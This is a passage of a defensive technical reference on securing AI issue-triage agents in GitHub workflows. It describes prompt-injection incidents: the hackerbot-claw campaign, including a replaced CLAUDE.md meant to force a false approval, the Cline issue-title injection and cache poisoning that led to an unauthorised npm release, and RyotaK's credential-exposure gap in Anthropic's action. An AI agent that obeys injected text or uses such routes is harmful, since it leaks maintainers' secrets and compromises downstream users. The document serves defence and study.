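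In December 2023, researchers at Stanford identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. But no record connected the dataset to all the models that descended from it, so nobody could produce a complete list of what to withdraw.

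### What is a list worth if it can't predict behaviour?

A person can read a prompt or a script and work out roughly what it does. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, so even a complete list of an agent's parts would not show how it will label the next issue.

The list is useful for other questions, such as which jobs used a compromised package. Some LiteLLM users didn't know they had the package when its malicious versions came out. A team with an SBOM for each run could have searched for those versions and found out within minutes which jobs to investigate and which credentials to replace, without knowing anything about the agent's behaviour.

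A list can also narrow the search for the cause when behaviour changes. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Its answers get worse during two weeks in which the team rebuilds the document index, tightens a filter and edits the prompt, but monitoring shows normal speed and few errors. Unless each answer has a record of the versions that produced it, the team can't tell which change came first or which answers it affected.

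The triage team could save the hashes of its prompt, skill and tool definitions with every label, along with the package versions and the model's name. Suppose wrong labels become common on a Thursday, and the only recorded change that day was to the documentation server's tool definition. The team would suspect that change first, though the model could also have changed while keeping the same name. To check, the team can restore the old tool definition in its test repository and rerun its 200 old issues.

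## Can a fully pinned agent still be turned against its pipeline?

Suppose the triage team has pinned everything it can: the actions, the agent program, the tool definitions, the prompt, the skill and the model snapshot. The next run still starts with a new issue, which a stranger may have written to redirect the agent. If the model follows the stranger's text as though it came from the team, the attack is a prompt injection.

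A hash can't prevent this, because it shows that content matches a version somebody has already approved, and a new issue has no earlier version. The team could hash each issue as it arrives, but that would only record what the agent read.

### Trusting everyone who can open an issue

Ordinary scripts also process strangers' text. If a script adds the label "bug" to every issue that contains the word "crash", a stranger can easily get the wrong label added, but can't make the script do anything else unless it has a programming error. A language model, however, receives the team's prompt and the stranger's issue as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to work on. Microsoft (2026) points out that GitHub's workflows were designed for deterministic automation, whereas with agents, natural language can act as an instruction.

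Transitive trust usually covers the people who can change a component. With a triage agent on a public repository, it also covers anyone with a GitHub account, and they don't have to steal a credential or move a tag first.

Newer models resist injection better, but not perfectly. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) cites Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, compared with 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. If the attempts were independent, that would be about 0.24% and 0.52% per attempt. These rates are low, but opening issues is free and the agent runs on every one. A real attacker can also learn from each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

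### The flaw in Anthropic's action

By default, Anthropic's action runs only for people with write access to the repository. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found that the action also accepted any GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub. Anyone can create an app and use it to open issues in a public repository, even if the repository's administrators haven't installed it. A stranger could therefore send text to an agent that was meant to read only trusted text.

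Such an issue could lead the agent to reveal credentials from its job. The attacker could then exchange them for a token with write access to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

Anthropic used a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker with write access there could have changed the action's code and pointed the `v1` tag at the new version, exposing every user of that tag, as in the tj-actions attack. Workflows pinned to an earlier genuine commit would have kept running the old code, so RyotaK's claim that every repository using the action would have been compromised is a little too strong.

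But that pinned workflow would also have kept the flaw. RyotaK reported the gap on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on January 16. Anthropic released further fixes until April, and version 1.0.94 includes them all. Teams on `v1` received the fixes automatically, while teams that had pinned a commit had to update the pin. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 on a ten-point severity scale and paid RyotaK $4,800.

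#### Which advisory belongs to which flaw

RyotaK's write-up gives no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. CVE-2026-47751 identifies a different flaw in the same action, reported by a researcher called reptou, and is easy to mistake for RyotaK's. OSV's two records of reptou's flaw, *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) and *CVE-2026-47751* (2026), both list 1.0.74 as the fixed version. A team that relied on the CVE record could therefore stop at 1.0.74 and miss later fixes.

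Since the fix for reptou's flaw, the action takes the agent's settings and MCP configuration from the project's own branch, even when it is working on a stranger's pull request. Before the fix, a team could review and commit those files and still run the agent with the stranger's version of them.

#### Did anyone exploit it?

RyotaK reports no real attack through the app gap, but attackers did exploit variants of a second problem in Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage. The example let any GitHub user start the agent and gave the agent's token permission to change issues. RyotaK showed how this permission, which Anthropic's documentation treated as suitably limited, could lead to full control of a repository. An attacker with the token could edit an issue after a trusted user had written it, and a second agent with more access would then read the altered text.

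Anthropic responded by making the action ignore edits made after the run was triggered. Something like a pin does work on input here, because a trusted person has vouched for one particular version of the text. But the cutoff has been hard to enforce. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a later flaw, which Anthropic rated high severity, that let text created after the cutoff reach an agent with write access.

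### What hackerbot-claw tried

Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for weak workflows and attacked them. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and Datadog.

Most of the attacks exploited ordinary workflow errors, such as running code from a stranger's pull request or passing an unchecked branch name to the command line, and did not target an agent. The late-February break-in at Trivy was one of these.

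Sharma's report gives the number of successful attacks as four, five or six in different passages. The evidence is strongest for the attacks on the awesome-go list, the Akri project, Trivy and Datadog, where either run logs show or the owners confirm that the attacker's code ran. At Microsoft's project, the main sign that it ran was a step that took over two and a half minutes when it should have been nearly instant.

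#### The altered instruction file

On February 28, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request to ambient-code/platform, which used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The pull request replaced `CLAUDE.md`, the project instructions that the agent reads when it starts. The new instructions were meant to make the agent commit an unauthorised change and post a false approval.

The workflow downloaded the attacker's version of the repository, so the agent loaded the altered file as trusted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused to follow the file and warned the maintainers in its review. The attacker tried again with wording that looked more like normal review guidelines, and Claude refused that too.

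Sharma's report describes a second defence, although its summary calls Claude's detection the only one that held. The agent could use only a short list of commands, none of which could edit files or commit changes. If Claude had followed the instructions, this list should have stopped the commit. It would not have stopped the false approval, because the agent was allowed to post comments.

#### Two issues for a triage agent

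The attack on Datadog is the closest match to the triage agent described in this reference. On February 27, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in the repository of Datadog's main monitoring program, where a workflow used Anthropic's action to assign issues to teams. The issues were meant to make the agent relabel every open issue and edit the file that lists who must review changes. Claude refused both times. Hamsen and colleagues say that a successful injection would not have given the attacker any sensitive secrets or a way to insert code.

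They also noticed that the attacker knew some of the defensive instructions in the agent's prompt. Anyone can read a prompt in a public repository, so an attacker can write text that gets around its defences.

Claude refused all four known attempts, but that is weak evidence that it would refuse the next one. Even if the attempts were independent, an agent with a failure rate of about 53% would still refuse four in a row 5% of the time. The injected text was also fairly crude.

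Hamsen and colleagues' account of the other Datadog attack is a better guide to limiting damage. In a second repository, the attacker exploited a script, ran code and pushed a branch. The company's rules prevented changes to the main branch and to tags, and the job held no critical secrets, so the attacker could do little else.

### From an issue to a release: Cline

Cline is an AI coding assistant with a command-line version on npm. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that on December 21, 2025, the company added a triage workflow that any GitHub user could start by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt of an agent that could run commands on the runner.

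The triage job's token could read the code and change issues, but not change the code. The weakness was a cache that the triage workflow shared with the nightly release workflow. GitHub keeps files in a cache so later jobs don't have to download them again. Code running in the triage job could put altered files in the cache, and the release job would then run them with access to Cline's publishing credentials.

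The security researcher Adnan Khan writes in *Clinejection* that he reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and got no reply to several follow-up messages. He made it public on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The company then tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one still worked. On February 17, somebody used it to publish version 2.3.0.

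The only change in that version was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* confirms that the program itself was identical to the previous release. Cline called the payload benign, though many users would object to finding an extra AI agent on their computers. The version was available for about eight hours.

The evidence linking the injected issue to the release is strong, although the step in which the token was stolen is a reconstruction. Cline has confirmed the vulnerable agent, the exposed token and the unauthorised release. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub records to recover a deleted issue from January 28 with an injection in its title. The issue's author had apparently copied a test from Khan's public practice repository. Khan found signs of cache tampering between January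 31 and February 3, but was more cautious about the starting point, calling the triage workflow the most obvious path.

#### What pinning did in this case

The workflow named a dated model snapshot, `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`. When Khan tested an injection in a copy of the repository, the model followed it every time. The pin helped make the copy a good match for the original. An attacker can also easily reproduce a public workflow that lists exact versions, and practise on it.

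Pinning an earlier version protected Cline users from 2.3.0. A three-day cooldown would have too, because the release was available for less than three days. StepSecurity found that the release lacked the attestations that came with legitimate versions, so an installer that required them would have rejected it. Cline has since switched to publishing through GitHub Actions with short-lived credentials, according to The Hacker News (2026). This removes the long-lived token, but malicious code could still run inside the release workflow.

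OpenAI's Codex had an arrangement similar to Cline's. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) described a route from Codex's issue-labelling workflow towards its npm release.

### Separating the agent from the job that writes

Since no model refuses every injection, the team should decide what the agent could do if it obeyed a stranger completely. For labelling issues, the answer can be very little. The team can split the work into two jobs:

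```yaml
jobs:
  choose-label:
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    # the agent runs here and outputs one word
  apply-label:
    needs: choose-label
    permissions:
      issues: write
    # a script checks the word and adds the label
```

The second job contains no model. Its script accepts the word only if it is on a fixed list, and otherwise stops. Hamsen and colleagues recommend this kind of check, and their sample workflow gives the write token only to the step that adds the label. The sample runs everything in one job, but two jobs are safer because each has its own runner, so code that escapes the agent's restrictions is not on the machine that receives the token.

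A fixed list of labels also limits leaks. With eight possible labels, each run can reveal at most three bits, so an attacker would need at least 54 issues to extract a 160-bit key. A free-text comment could reveal the whole key in one run. If the team wants a comment with each label, the script can post one that a person wrote in advance.

Restricting the agent's tools also helps, but this barrier is weaker when the agent program enforces the restriction itself. By June 2026, RyotaK had reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. Read-only tools can also be dangerous. Microsoft found that an injected agent might use the action's file-reading tool to reach sensitive files on the runner.

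The Cline case shows why the team has to consider both the token's permissions and what else the job can write to, such as caches, logs and public run summaries. Khan advises against restoring caches in any workflow that holds publishing credentials, and Cline has removed caches from its release workflows.

### GitHub's staged design

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system that compiles a Markdown file into a workflow, builds this separation in. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes four main stages:

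| Stage | What it works with | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The issue's text, which it cleans | Nothing in the repository |
| Agent | The cleaned text and a read-only token | Nothing directly; it saves its requests in a file |
| Threat detection | The saved requests and the original prompt | Nothing; it passes or blocks them |
| Safe outputs | Requests that passed | Only the permitted kinds, such as adding a label |

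The agent runs in a container, and a firewall sends its web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. Another proxy can hold the key for the model so that the key stays out of the agent's container.

This design would have blocked the direct route in most of the attacks above. If a prompt injection made a triage agent ask to edit code and the workflow allowed only label changes, no later job would carry out the request.

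#### What the stages leave open

The firewall can't stop a leak through a permitted site. Sharma, whose company sells a similar filter, notes that every hackerbot-claw attack relied on contacting one outside domain, so a filter would have helped. But in RyotaK's example, the secrets could appear in a public summary on GitHub. The code in the tj-actions attack also printed secrets in GitHub's logs.

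Read-only access doesn't protect information that the agent shouldn't read. Levi's *GitLost* reports that a public issue could lead a GitHub Agentic Workflow to leak data from the same organisation's private repositories. To avoid this, the agent's token should cover only the repository where the issue was opened.

Cleaning the text helps against hidden comments, links and control characters. But it can't remove an instruction in plain English without also removing ordinary bug reports, which often contain sentences like "run this command to reproduce the error".

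The threat detector is a language model and by default uses the same AI engine as the agent. Suppose one malicious issue in 100 fools the agent and one in 20 fools the detector. If the failures are independent, one in 2,000 gets past both. But if the same wording tends to fool both, the rate could be as high as one in 100.

GitHub also filters content before the agent reads it, and in public repositories the default setting admits only text from owners, members and collaborators. This is a strong defence for an agent that reviews the team's own changes, but it hides most of the issues that a public triage agent is supposed to sort. A team running a triage agent therefore has to lower the setting and rely on the other stages.

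Even if every stage works as intended, a stranger can still get an issue mislabelled. Labelling a bug as "question" hardly matters, but a wrong label matters more if another workflow reacts to it, for example by starting an agent with write access whenever an issue is marked "approved". The fixed list should therefore leave out any label that triggers another workflow.

### Blocking pull_request_target

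The `pull_request_target` trigger gives a workflow access to the project's secrets even when a stranger's pull request starts it, as happened at SpotBugs. If the workflow also runs the stranger's code, that code can steal the secrets. Attackers exploited this combination in Trivy and awesome-go, and ambient-code's workflow had it too.

From December 2, 2026, GitHub blocks the `pull_request_target` trigger in public repositories unless an administrator's policy explicitly allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). GitHub had planned to start a month earlier. Private and internal repositories are unaffected.

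GitHub (2026) had taken a different approach to the same problem in June, when it released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, which by default refuses to download a stranger's code in such a workflow. It planned to add the same protection to older supported versions in July. Workflows that use tags such as `v4` would get it automatically, but those pinned to an older commit need an update. Socket points out that a workflow can still download the code by other means, such as running Git directly.

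Neither change protects the triage agent, because it starts when someone opens an issue. Cline's workflow also used that trigger, and the attacks on Akri, Microsoft and Datadog's scanner began with a comment. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) quotes two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, who warn that a few triggers let strangers start workflows that may have access to secrets.

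Administrators can also restrict who may start workflows, using rules that GitHub (2026) introduced in June. If only maintainers could start the triage agent, one of them would have to read each stranger's issue before the agent ran. That would keep out obvious attacks, but reading issues is most of the work the agent was meant to save.
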